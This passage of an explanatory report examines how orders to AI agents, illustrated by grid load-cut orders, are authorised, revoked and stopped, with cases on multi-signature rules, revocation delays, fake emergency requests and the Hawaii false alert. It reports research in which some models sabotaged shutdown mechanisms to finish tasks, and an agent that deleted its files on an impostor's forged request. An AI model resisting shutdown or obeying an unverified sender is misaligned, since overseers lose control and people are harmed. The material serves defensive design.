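The law could require a second signature on load-cut orders from an institution that the regulator doesn't control, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. The replacements could then not order a cut alone. The gate would have to check that the signatures come from different institutions. Forethought suggests requiring authorisation from several parties for autonomous weapons.

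Institutions that must agree can also block each other. In Libya, 43 days passed between the Presidential Council's decrees and the House's vote for a new governor. The High Council of State was divided over who had won its 6 August presidential vote, as Koury (2024) told the UN Security Council in *Remarks by Officer-in-Charge/Deputy Special Representative of the Secretary-General Stephanie Koury*. If the deal had depended on the president's signature, someone would first have had to decide who the president was. The signatures of 112 members made that unnecessary. A register of public offices could likewise let a majority of members sign for a body whose chair is in dispute.

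The institutions can approve urgent orders in advance. Parliament and the regulator might jointly sign a mandate that lets the regulator alone order cuts of up to 20 megawatts for two hours during a declared shortage. A larger or longer cut would need new signatures from both. If the two deadlocked, the regulator could still give the grid some protection.

Coercion is harder to guard against, because a signature made at gunpoint is as valid as any other. Koury mentioned reports that security agencies in Tripoli had threatened members of the High Council. Signers in different cities, with different employers, are harder to threaten at once. Each could also have a duress key, whose signature looks normal to the coercer but alerts the sites. This fails if the coercer knows about the key and the signer is too frightened to use it. Kabir protected his key staff by taking them abroad, but this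 left him in control of his country's payment systems from exile. If one group can coerce every signer in the country, adding more domestic signers doesn't help, and only someone beyond the group's reach can refuse, as the foreign banks did.

### Mandates that expire unless renewed

Capturing the regulator would be less useful if its power to order cuts expired automatically. Suppose this power lapses every 90 days unless parliament signs a renewal. People who seize the regulator on a random day would have an average of 45 days left to use it. Weekly renewals would reduce this to three and a half days.

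Frequent renewals can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled meeting or a broken signing device. If each renewal has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 4% with four renewals and 41% with fifty-two. A lapse in January could leave nobody with the power to order a cut in a snowstorm. Starting each renewal early would prevent most of these failures, but it wouldn't help if parliament were deadlocked or soldiers had shut it down.

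The power could therefore shrink instead of disappearing. Without a renewal, the limit might fall from 50 megawatts per site to 10, which would keep a little protection for the grid but also leave a little power with the people who had seized the regulator. This doesn't help if they also control parliament, because they can then renew their own mandate.

### Referral to a court or another named arbiter

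If two boards still claim to control the regulator, someone has to choose between them. The American procedure for foreign reserves is a useful model because it names the arbiter before any dispute, covers only who may give orders about the property, and protects a bank that acts on the arbiter's decision. A law on load cuts could name a court in the same way and require every site to install the court's public key. On the morning of 14 January, the court would sign a notice that the dismissed board still speaks for the regulator and that key 31 is suspended. The gate would then refuse the replacements' order at 18:00, and the law would protect the site from penalties for refusing.

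The arbiter may be captured or disputed too. On 1 October 2024, Libya's Supreme Court rejected the constitutional court judges whom the House of Representatives had appointed a week earlier, leaving the country without agreement on who should hear constitutional disputes. A higher arbiter could have the same problem, so the site eventually has to accept some authority without further proof, as it does with a root of trust. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by choosing a body that would be difficult to seize along with the regulator, and by naming a successor in case it cannot act.

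A named arbiter could also make it too easy to paralyse an office, since rivals might invent a dispute just to stop the regulator from giving orders. Only a signed notice from the court should therefore change what the gate accepts, not a press release or a message from one of the claimants. A temporary notice should lapse after a few days unless the court renews it.

A real shortage may begin before the court rules. The data centre can still confirm the shortage with the grid operator and switch to its own generators on its owner's authority, without deciding which board is legitimate. The gate would log the switch as the owner's decision, not as obedience to the replacements. The New York Fed could not act on its own authority in this way with Myanmar's reserves, because the money was not its own.

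## Withdrawing authority and stopping work already under way

Revocation means withdrawing a key, credential or delegation before it expires, and it takes effect only in systems that have received notice of it. The court's notice suspending key 31 therefore protects the data centre only if it reaches the gate before the replacements' order does. In the example, the registry publishes its register every hour, so if the court signed the notice at 17:40 and the next copy came out at 18:30, the gate would still obey the order at 18:00.

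*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that can call for a revocation, including the end of a task, a leaked credential, a changed prompt or model, tampering with an agent's memory, and unusual patterns of calls. Some of these only raise suspicion, so the paper's distinction between suspended and retired credentials is useful. The grid operator can suspend its dispatch agent at the first odd message and restore it if nothing turns out to be wrong.

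### How a verifier finds out

The issuer of a credential can publish a signed revocation list, which the gate downloads periodically, or the gate can ask the issuer's server about each credential as it arrives. The holder can instead fetch a recent signed statement of the credential's status and attach it to each request, which web engineers call stapling. The issuer can also make credentials expire so soon that it never needs to revoke them.

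| Method | Delay before the gate refuses | If the issuer's server is down | What the issuer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the next list arrives | The gate uses its last copy until that is too old | Who downloads the list |
| Live query | Very short, but every check waits for an answer | The gate gets no answer | Who checks which credential, and when |
| Attached status statement | Until the statement expires | The holder uses its last statement until it expires | When the holder fetches a statement |
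| Short lifetime | Until the credential expires | The holder cannot renew | When the holder renews |

For years, web browsers used live queries under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate had been revoked. These queries could show a certificate issuer which sites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, did not keep this information, but warned in *Ending OCSP* that the law could compel an issuer to collect it. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that in August 2023 the body that sets the industry's rules voted to make live queries optional and revocation lists mandatory. It also reports that Let's Encrypt was then answering about twelve billion queries a day, with almost no benefit to security. Some browsers never sent the query, and others accepted the certificate if no answer came, even though an attacker who can intercept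 a connection can usually block the query too.

Privacy matters less for load cuts, since the regulator already knows the sites. But if a contractor ran the status server, it would see a burst of queries from seventy-five sites whenever a cut was under way. IETF's *Token Status List* (2024) avoids this by assigning each credential a position in a long row of bits, often using one bit per credential. Compression keeps the list small even for millions of credentials. A verifier downloads the whole list, so the issuer cannot tell which credential the verifier is checking.

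*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the delay of a live check acceptable in most cases because networks are widely available. Network access is a poor assumption for an order sent during a winter storm. The paper's alternative is tokens that last about five minutes, but agents also need a working connection to renew them.

### How much a revoked agent can still do

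Suppose the grid operator discovers at 18:00 that someone has stolen its dispatch agent's key and token. The token lasts 15 minutes, and the gates check it offline, allowing one minute for clock differences. If the operator issued the token just before 18:00, the gates will accept it for up to 16 more minutes. If the gates instead use a status list that the operator refreshes every five minutes and distributes within one minute, the revocation reaches them within about six minutes. At 40 actions a minute, the thief can take up to 640 actions in the first case and about 240 in the second.

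*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) uses the same calculation, request rate multiplied by token lifetime, to show why agents need different limits from people. In the last minute that a revoked token still works, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while software making 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

For load cuts, even six minutes is too long, because a thief who sends 40 orders a minute can reach all seventy-five sites in under two minutes. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of operations instead of the time. After n operations, the agent must obtain a fresh credential, which the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent's authority. In a simulation of an agent that performed 100 operations per time step, a token lasting 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, a revocation notice that took five steps to arrive allowed 500, and a limit of 50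 operations allowed 50. These figures follow from the formulas, so the simulation checks the arithmetic and is not evidence from a working system. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents with limits of 50 each could perform 500 operations in total.

Something outside the agent has to count its orders, because a thief would not count them honestly. The grid operator could give the dispatch agent ten single-use permissions at a time, each for one named site. The gates already record which permission numbers have been used, so they could enforce the limit. A thief with one batch could then order cuts of at most 400 megawatts instead of 3 gigawatts. However, the agent would have to go back to the operator's server seven times to reach every site.

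### When the status information is too old

Blackburn and colleagues point out that a credential with a valid signature and an unexpired date may still have been revoked since its issue. They require either a live status check or a sufficiently recent signed status statement. Each kind of evidence has its own maximum age, which depends on factors including its source and the risk of the transaction.

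The gate should calculate a status list's age from the signed timestamp inside it, because an attacker can resend an old list. It should also reject any list older than one it has already accepted. If the newest list has passed its maximum age, the gate can try a second source, such as a mirror server or a statement attached to the request. If that fails, the gate can refuse the request (failing closed) or let it go ahead (failing open). The sixth step of the verifier's checks requires the gate to refuse a 40-megawatt cut in this case, but a request to read the power meter could safely go ahead on an hour-old list.

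The maximum age also determines how long a thief has. If the gate accepts lists up to 30 minutes old, a thief who blocks new ones can extend the six minutes to 30. If the operator combines the two methods, a 15-minute token lifetime reduces the worst case to 16 minutes.

### A revocation can arrive without taking effect

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways that controlled access to files and databases. Two receivers each passed revocation notices on to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, so the revocation appeared to the sender to have worked. But its four gateways kept accepting the revoked authority, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. None did in normal operation or after the researchers restored the connection.

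The result was identical in all 30 rounds, and again on a second set of machines. It shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of enforcement, but it does not measure how often real systems fail, because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the cut-off gateways. In another experiment, an agent could choose its next step after a revocation. The system refused all 31 of the agent's later calls when the revocation reached the point of enforcement. When the revocation reached only storage, 344 calls went through and produced 145 changes to files or databases.

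Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if every gateway on a fixed list confirms that it now refuses the credential, and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further effects during a set period. For load cuts, the regulator could collect a signed confirmation from each gate and compare the confirmations with readings from the site's power meter.

### Work that outlives the credential

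Even after every gate has confirmed a withdrawal, work that agents have already handed to other systems may continue. Suppose the regulator orders the cut at 18:00 and withdraws it at 18:04 because a power station has come back into service. By then, the generator controller has accepted a command to switch over at 18:06, a sub-agent with its own token is pausing customers' jobs, and a cloud company has reserved machines for some of those jobs and queued the transfers. Each of these systems checked the agent's authority when it took on the task and may never check again.

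Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that the usual ways of confirming a stop can fail. In their example, a remote worker program acts under two independent sources of authority, A and B. Work under A has queued a message and reserved something at a provider. The controller then shuts A down. It gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes A's token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, yet the worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real action. Shutting down the worker would prevent that but also end its legitimate work under B. At the data centre, A could be the regulator's order, and B the owner's instruction to move jobs for maintenance.

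Zhu and Wang call a source of authority a root. Their goal, "root-scoped quiescence", is a state in which one root can no longer cause any new action, even if other work continues. For the load-cut order, the procedure would be:

1. **Make the cut.** A central ledger retires the current version of the regulator's authority. Nobody can now issue, pass on or widen authority under that version. The same entry fixes a list of every system that could hold work under the order, and of the messages still in transit between them.
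2. **Find the dependent work.** This includes tokens, sub-agents, queued messages, timers and reservations.
3. **Install the fences.** Each provider sets a barrier at the last point where it checks authority, and refuses every later attempt under the retired version. Some actions may get through after the cut but before a provider's fence is in place, and the provider must issue a receipt for each.
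4. **Move independent work.** A task that also has valid authority from the owner can continue, but only after a recorded switch to that authority, with no change to what the task does. A task that needs both approvals has to stop.
5. **Account for every message.** Each one must end in exactly one way: accepted, refused at a fence, or expired. Otherwise, two providers could both truthfully report empty queues while a message was on its way between them.
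6. **Combine the reports.** Each provider signs a report, and a verifier reaches a verdict on all of them together.

The verdict is *quiescent* if the reports are complete and account for everything. It is *not quiescent* if they show live work, such as an open task or an unanswered message. If they show no live work but evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, the verdict is *indeterminate*. A provider's silence, however long, never justifies a quiescent verdict.

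A fence at 18:05 would stop the 18:06 switchover only if the generator controller checks authority again just before it acts. If the controller last checked when it accepted the command, the switchover goes ahead, and the procedure only ensures that there is a receipt for it. The data centre should therefore choose equipment that checks authority as late as possible.

### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the procedure on 17 cases, and each had the outcome they had specified beforehand.

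| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged, no cut or fence | 2 | Late action accepted |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Late action accepted, *not quiescent* |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Late action refused, *quiescent* |
| Restart, or a process with an outdated copy of the ledger | 2 | Late action refused, *quiescent* |
| Work switched to another valid authority | 1 | Work continues, *quiescent* |
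| Actions accepted before the fence, all with receipts | 1 | *Quiescent* |
| Open task or message in transit | 2 | *Not quiescent* |
| Provider that nobody can inspect, or a missing fence | 2 | *Indeterminate* |
| Misuse of evidence or authority, such as showing one of two required approvals | 4 | Refused |

The first three rows are the most informative because the worker had scheduled the same kind of action in each case, and only the fence stopped it. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the hashes to match the alterations.

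The tests used a real worker process but no outside providers, and the worker's "actions" were harmless entries in a local file. Zhu and Wang tested cancellation alone and a cut without a fence, but they only analysed process exit and token revocation. Their proof assumes that the list of systems is complete and that each provider can find its dependent work and install a fence. If one provider can do neither, the verdict may stay indeterminate for ever. The data centre would have to write these requirements into its contracts with the cloud company and the maker of the generator controller.

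A quiescent verdict also does not undo actions already taken. If the site has already switched to its generators, reconnecting it is a new action that needs its own authority.

### Who may give a stop order

An impostor can also give a stop order. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent, Ash, that deleted its own files at the request of someone posing as its owner. During a power shortage, a forged cancellation of an order to cut 40 megawatts of demand would keep that demand on the grid.

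A cancellation can use the same signed fields as the load-cut order, plus the unique number of the order it cancels. Replaying it is harmless, because cancelling an order twice has the same effect as cancelling it once. It needs no expiry date, but a general command to pause the agent does, because someone could otherwise save it and replay it during the next emergency.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares the rules on who may stop different kinds of machinery. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator in an emergency, since the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. At a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where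 people can get off safely.

A stop control that is open to everyone can fail because nobody uses it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a publicity campaign. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. People can also misuse an open control. One British train company counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018.

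Several companies control different parts of an AI agent, which makes it harder to stop. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping the agent at one of these can leave work running elsewhere or affect far more people than intended. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

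Perez argues that a stop command needs authentication and a check that its sender is allowed to order that particular intervention. Both checks should run outside the agent, and the agent should not decide whether a valid command binds it. Perez cites an experiment in which some 2025 models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt made most of them more likely to resist, even though the system prompt ranks above the user's messages. The scenario was artificial, and resistance to shutdown was much rarer in a benchmark of realistic situations. Even if a model resists, its operator can cut off its credentials or connections, because the program around the model is ordinary software.

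Who should be able to stop the data centre's agent depends on what the stop does. A pause that leaves the equipment as it is does limited harm, so anyone in the control room could be allowed to press a pause button. The locked door provides some authentication, because a remote attacker can't press the button. But a pause must not take effect between the site disconnecting from the grid and its generators taking over, or the site will lose power. Cancelling the regulator's order affects the whole grid, so it should require a signature from the regulator, which has a view of the wider system.

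The regulator could also require fewer signatures to suspend a key than to order a cut. With the five officials from the earlier calculation, a 2-of-5 rule would make it easier to get a suspension signed in time, and an attacker's chance of forging one would still be only about 2%. Letting any one official suspend the key would make forgery about ten times as likely, which is too risky when a false suspension could block cuts at seventy-five sites in a real shortage. Lifting a suspension should still take three signatures, so that a thief with two stolen shares cannot reverse it. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found none that specifies who may authorise a system's return to service.

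### When an agent's authority ends in law

An agent that ignores a valid stop order may keep running, but it no longer has its principal's authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that under the common law, a principal ends an agency relationship by revoking the agent's authority. They propose a system in which revocation depends only partly, or not at all, on the agent's cooperation. Revoking one credential would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Once software at other organisations received the revocation, it would refuse all these credentials, even if the agent kept sending requests.

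A principal that has presented an agent as authorised can remain liable after revoking that authority. It is still bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation, a doctrine lawyers call ostensible authority. In an English case of 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's authority, but he was still bound to a trader who had not heard about it. Similarly, if the grid operator revokes its dispatch agent's authority at 18:00 and the data centre unknowingly obeys the agent at 18:04, the operator may have to pay for the lost computing time. The operator therefore also faces legal risk during the six or sixteen minutes in the exposure calculation.

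Blycha and colleagues propose recording when the principal revoked the authority and when the revocation reached each recipient. A contract between the grid operator and the data centre could state that a recorded revocation counts as notice from that moment. Whether it also counts as notice to anyone outside the contract would depend on legislation.

These rules fit the grid operator better than the regulator. In common-law countries, a public office generally cannot gain a power that statute withholds by appearing to have it. A site that obeyed the regulator's order in good faith after a court had suspended the key might therefore have no claim against the regulator. The site would need protection in the statute, as Federal Reserve banks have when they pay on a certified person's order.

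## What to do when there is too little time to check

A company that receives an EU order to hand over data within eight hours has time to phone the court. The order to cut load allows only ten minutes, and some of the checks a careful engineer would want take longer.

### Where the ten minutes go

Suppose the regulator drafts the order at 18:00 and wants the cut in place by 18:10. With invented but plausible times for each step, the evening might go like this:

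| Step | Time taken | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Three duty officers read and sign the order | 4 minutes | 18:04:00 |
| The grid operator's agent forwards it | 5 seconds | 18:04:05 |
| The gate checks the signature, fields and delegations against its own copy of the register | Under a tenth of a second | 18:04:05 |
| The gate fetches a new status list | Up to 1 minute | 18:05:05 |
| The generators start and take over 40 megawatts | 3 minutes | 18:08:05 |

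This leaves just under two minutes. A phone call to the regulator might take five. If two boards claim to run the regulator, finding out which one does could take hours. A court could need days to decide whether the order was lawful.

A shortage of time is never a reason to skip the signature check, which takes less than a millisecond. Nearly all the time is spent on people and machinery. Signing takes four minutes only if at least three of the five officers answer, and with the probabilities used earlier, fewer than three answer in about one emergency in seventeen. The status list may arrive within seconds but still omit a revocation made in the last few minutes.

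Much of the slow work can happen before 18:00. The gate can fetch a status list every few minutes all evening, so that it has a recent one when the order comes. Lawyers can study the regulator's powers in October. But an unplanned doubt may still arise. If the engineer on duty finds the order odd and wants to phone the regulator, the site has to decide whether to cut its load before or after the call.

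### When to obey before checking

The answer depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the order is genuine, given everything the site already knows. Let D be the loss from delay, meaning the harm done if a genuine order has to wait for the check. Let F be the loss from obeying a false order. Obeying before checking is better only if

p × D > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (D + F).

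If the operator sets D at 10 and F at 50 on the same scale, the site should obey first only if p is above 50/60, or about 0.83.

Now suppose that eight of every ten urgent messages ordering a cut are forged. With no other evidence, p is 0.2. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 from waiting and 0.8 × 50 = 40 from obeying, so the site should wait unless the loss from delay is more than 200.

If checking the signature stops 999 forgeries in 1,000, only 0.008 forged messages remain for every two genuine ones, and p rises to 0.996. Waiting for the phone call now has an expected loss of nearly 10 and obeying has one of about 0.2, so the site should cut its load and phone later. The figure of 999 is an assumption, and it would be far too high if someone had stolen the regulator's key. But a fast check that a forger can't pass will usually improve the decision more than a slow check that can be passed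 by lying well.

D is only the harm caused by waiting for the check to finish. If the check takes a millisecond, D is practically zero, so the rule never favours skipping the check.

### Why a claim of urgency is not evidence

Delay does more harm when a message is urgent, but accepting weaker proof for urgent messages gives forgers a reason to mark theirs urgent. Suppose the sites in a region receive 100 genuine orders in a year, two of them urgent, and eight forged ones, so about 93% of all orders are genuine. If the gates skip some checks for urgent orders, a sensible forger marks all eight forgeries urgent. The gates then apply their weakest checks to a group of ten orders that includes every forgery, while the 98 ordinary orders, all genuine, get the full checks.

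The sender also controls how bad the emergency sounds. If p is 0.2, a forger only has to describe a disaster whose harm the agent will put at more than 200. A language model is especially vulnerable to this if it weighs the harms case by case with the forger's description of them in its context.

Evidence of urgency is more reliable if it comes from a source the sender can't tamper with. For example, when demand for electricity exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and the site can measure this at its own meter. A low reading is a good reason to believe there is a shortage and to prepare for a cut. It doesn't show who sent the order, because a forger can wait for a real shortage before sending a fake one.

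### Fake emergencies from real police accounts

US police can sometimes get a user's data from a company without a subpoena or warrant by sending an emergency data request, in which an officer attests that someone may be hurt or killed unless the company acts quickly. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site on computer crime, reported that criminals were sending such requests from police email accounts they had broken into. The chat service Discord answered one by handing over the internet address history of accounts linked to an 18-year-old's phone number. Discord had confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account, but an intruder was using it. A hacker told the site that Discord usually replied within an hour. Two days later, KrebsOnSecurity (2022) noted that Apple and Meta had also complied with fake requests.

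Kodex, which screens police requests for technology companies, told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that it had handled 1,597 emergency requests in twelve months and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second round of verification. Some of the 485 may have come from real officers who didn't complete the procedure, and Kodex has a commercial interest in a high figure because it sells the screening. If all 485 were forged, the probability p that a request was genuine was about 0.7 before the second round. With losses of 10 and 50, that is too low to justify answering before checking.

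A company would have to put the loss from delay above 22 to justify it. For a kidnapped child, the company might reasonably put the loss much higher. But everyone who sends an emergency request attests that a life is in danger, so the company can't use the attestation to tell which requests deserve the higher figure. According to the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), criminals understand this and use the urgency to cut the analysis short.

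A high volume of requests makes careful checking harder. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or around 200 a day. Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops* describes how Charter Communications, an internet provider, gave a New York gamer's name, home address and phone numbers to an impostor within minutes in 2025. The impostor's group had registered a domain that differed from a Florida sheriff's only in its ending. It also used real officers' names and badge numbers, and made its calls appear to come from the sheriff's phone number. This account rests largely on what the hacker told the magazine Wired, and Charter declined to comment.

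Some companies catch fake emergency requests. According to the FBI, PayPal refused one that cited a child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. Such details are easy to forge. By 2024, one seller was charging $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request and offering refunds for failures, so anyone willing to pay could have a fake emergency request made about a chosen victim.

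### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a warning on their phones, televisions and radios that a ballistic missile was on its way. There was no missile. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave the US communications regulator, the FCC, a timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | A supervisor at the state's emergency agency starts a drill by playing a recorded message to the officers on duty |
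| 8:07 | One officer sends a live alert to the whole state |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, but the alerts already on people's phones stay there |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | They reach FEMA, the federal emergency agency, at the second attempt |
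| 8:45 | The correction goes out through the alert system |

The recording that led to Hawaii's false missile alert began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but mistakenly included "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert later wrote that they had heard only the second phrase, but investigators could not interview the officer to check this. The other officers in the room knew it was a drill, so the officer could have asked one of them in a few seconds. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. The software showed only the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which was the same for tests.

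Most broadcasters and all four national phone carriers passed the alert on within seconds, and the system gave them no discretion to question or stop it. Later in 2018, the FCC required broadcasters' equipment to reject alerts with invalid digital signatures or with expiry times outside set limits, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. This rule helps against forgers, but it wouldn't have helped in January, because a real officer had sent the alert with a valid login.

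The 38-minute delay in correcting the alert is the more instructive failure. The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but another 18 passed before staff met to discuss a proper correction. They had no procedure for one, and the public's calls had jammed their phone lines. According to ABC7, employees also believed they had to contact FEMA first. Once someone at FEMA answered, everyone agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds. Writing and sending the correction then took about 14 minutes. The agency has since prepared a template.

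A regulator that can order a cut within ten minutes should be able to cancel one just as fast. It could keep a cancellation form ready in the signing program and practise using it. It could also require two officers to approve every urgent order, which adds little delay if they are in the same room.

### Nuclear launch orders

Launch orders for American nuclear weapons have the tightest deadline of the four cases. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. By some estimates, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service quotes a former CIA director who described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

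Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, sets out the steps:

1. The president reads a code from a plastic card to a military command centre. The code launches nothing. It shows only that the caller is the president.
2. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, with the chosen plan, the time, and codes for authentication and for unlocking the weapons. It can send this within a minute.
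3. The launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message.
4. The crews turn their keys together. Land-based missiles could fire as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines would be ready in about 15.

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them all, so a few refusals don't block the order. This low threshold would be alarming if the crews didn't also need the unlocking codes, which come with the order.

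None of these steps tests whether the order is lawful, and the president needs no one else's agreement to give it. Lawyers review the standard options while the plans are being drawn up. The officers at the command centre have a duty to refuse an illegal order and can see the warning data, but a crew in an underground bunker has no way to know why the order came. Even a lawful, authentic order may rest on a false warning, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

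Staff can question an order more when they have more time. General Robert Kehler, who used to command the US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if the president called without any attack under way, staff would ask for reasons and bring in advisers. The United States has also made waiting less dangerous. Its submarines would probably survive a first strike, so the president can delay a response and still be able to retaliate. In the decision rule, this lowers D rather than raising p.

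The data centre's gate is in much the same position as a launch crew. It can confirm who sent the order and whether the order is within the approved limits, but it can't check whether there is a shortage. People in the regulator's control room should therefore decide whether a cut is justified, because they can see the state of the grid and can refuse to sign the order.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

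The last case is the order, mentioned earlier, that the US government gave Anthropic on Friday 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had talked to the company for hours that morning, so it had no reason to doubt that the demands were real. The dispute was over their basis and form.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. The deadline passed at 2:30 with the models still available. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

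The White House and Anthropic described the day differently. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix a way around the model's safeguards or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly after the chief executive refused. Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things.

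The government did not publish the directive, but Reuters saw a copy. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used before, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export specialists doubted that the power applied, since customers use the models remotely and the export rules don't cover remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questioned whether offering access counts as "releasing" technology.

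Before the text came out, Lawfare called the likely legal framework at least plausible on its face. It explained that the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and without the usual public consultation. The order's unusual form therefore didn't make it invalid.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The company could comply first because access could be restored later. Perez records that access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company had trained a new safeguard. Customers, including many the directive didn't cover, still lost up to 19 days of use.

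An operator could give an agent a similar rule for such cases. If a known official phoned, the agent would prepare, for example by working out which systems a shutdown would affect. It would act only on a written order that names its legal basis, and would record any objection for the operator's lawyers. The rule is harder to apply if the action is irreversible, because winning the legal argument later would not undo it.

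### Orders signed in advance

The regulator can prepare a load-cut order in advance, as nuclear planners do with their options. In the autumn, lawyers review a standard cut of 40 megawatts, the officers sign it, and every site stores it. When the cut is needed, the regulator only has to activate the order.

The regulator can use a hash to activate a signed order quickly. It picks a long random number, keeps it secret, and puts its hash in the order before signing. To activate the order, it sends out the number. Each gate hashes the number and checks that the result matches the hash in the order. Nobody can work out the number from its hash, so only someone who has the number can activate the order. The number needs just 32 bytes, so the slow radio channel could send it in about 1.3 seconds, compared with over two minutes for an ML-DSA-65 signature.

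An order that is valid all winter would be dangerous, because an attacker could intercept the secret, block it from reaching a site, and use it there on a mild day. The regulator should therefore sign a separate order, with its own secret, for each hour. Ninety days need 2,160 orders, whose ML-DSA-65 signatures take up about 7 megabytes.

The list of secrets is the weak point because a thief who copies it can activate any order on it without the officers. It therefore needs as much protection as the signing key. Circumstances may also have changed since the autumn. If the site now hosts an emergency call centre, the gate must detect this from the current register and refuse the order.

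An order signed in advance can't cover an emergency that nobody imagined. The US military can draw up new nuclear options during a crisis, with a faster legal review, but Knight-Boyle reports that there would only be time for small ones.

### Holding actions that staff can undo

The data centre's agent can take small, easily reversible steps instead of either obeying the order in full or waiting. It could start the generators without connecting them and pause 5 megawatts of low-priority computing, both on its owner's authority. If the order is genuine, the site will then need only a few more steps to obey it.

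Suppose the holding action avoids 6 of the 10 units of loss from delay if the order is genuine, and causes 1 unit of loss if it is false. Under the same rule, the action is now worth taking if p is above only 1/7, or about 0.14. Even at p = 0.2, the expected benefit of 1.2 units exceeds the expected loss of 0.8.

A temporary step can still do harm. Running the site on its batteries for five minutes during a phone call looks reversible from inside the site, but the grid loses 40 megawatts of demand at once, which may be what a forger wants. Smaller steps can add up across sites. If one forged message reaches seventy-five sites and each pauses 5 megawatts of load, demand falls by 375 megawatts within seconds. The sites could stagger their pauses over a minute or two, and the owner could limit how many unverified messages an agent may respond to in a day.

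Impostors also use holding actions to build trust. Matt Donahue, the founder of Kodex, told KrebsOnSecurity that his customers worry about fake police requests to freeze an account. In his hypothetical example, an impostor asks for a freeze, then returns days or weeks later and asks for the money. The company is more inclined to cooperate because it has already done so once. An agent with a memory could make the same mistake, so when it records a holding action, it should note that nobody had verified the sender.

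### Calling back on a known channel

The FBI advises companies that are suspicious of a request to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly came from. To do this safely, a company needs contact details that did not arrive with the request. The impostors in the Charter case could make a call appear to come from the sheriff's number, but a company that dialled that number itself would normally have reached the sheriff's office. Amazon's staff phoned to confirm one request from the same group, and Amazon said it noticed irregularities and blocked the impostor.

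Knowing the right names does little to prove that a sender has authority. In August 2026, a hacking group said it had stolen the contact details of 135,000 people from a UK police platform (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Hackers Claim They Stole a Directory of 135,000 UK Police Contacts*). Anyone who bought such a list could give a real officer's name, rank and email address.

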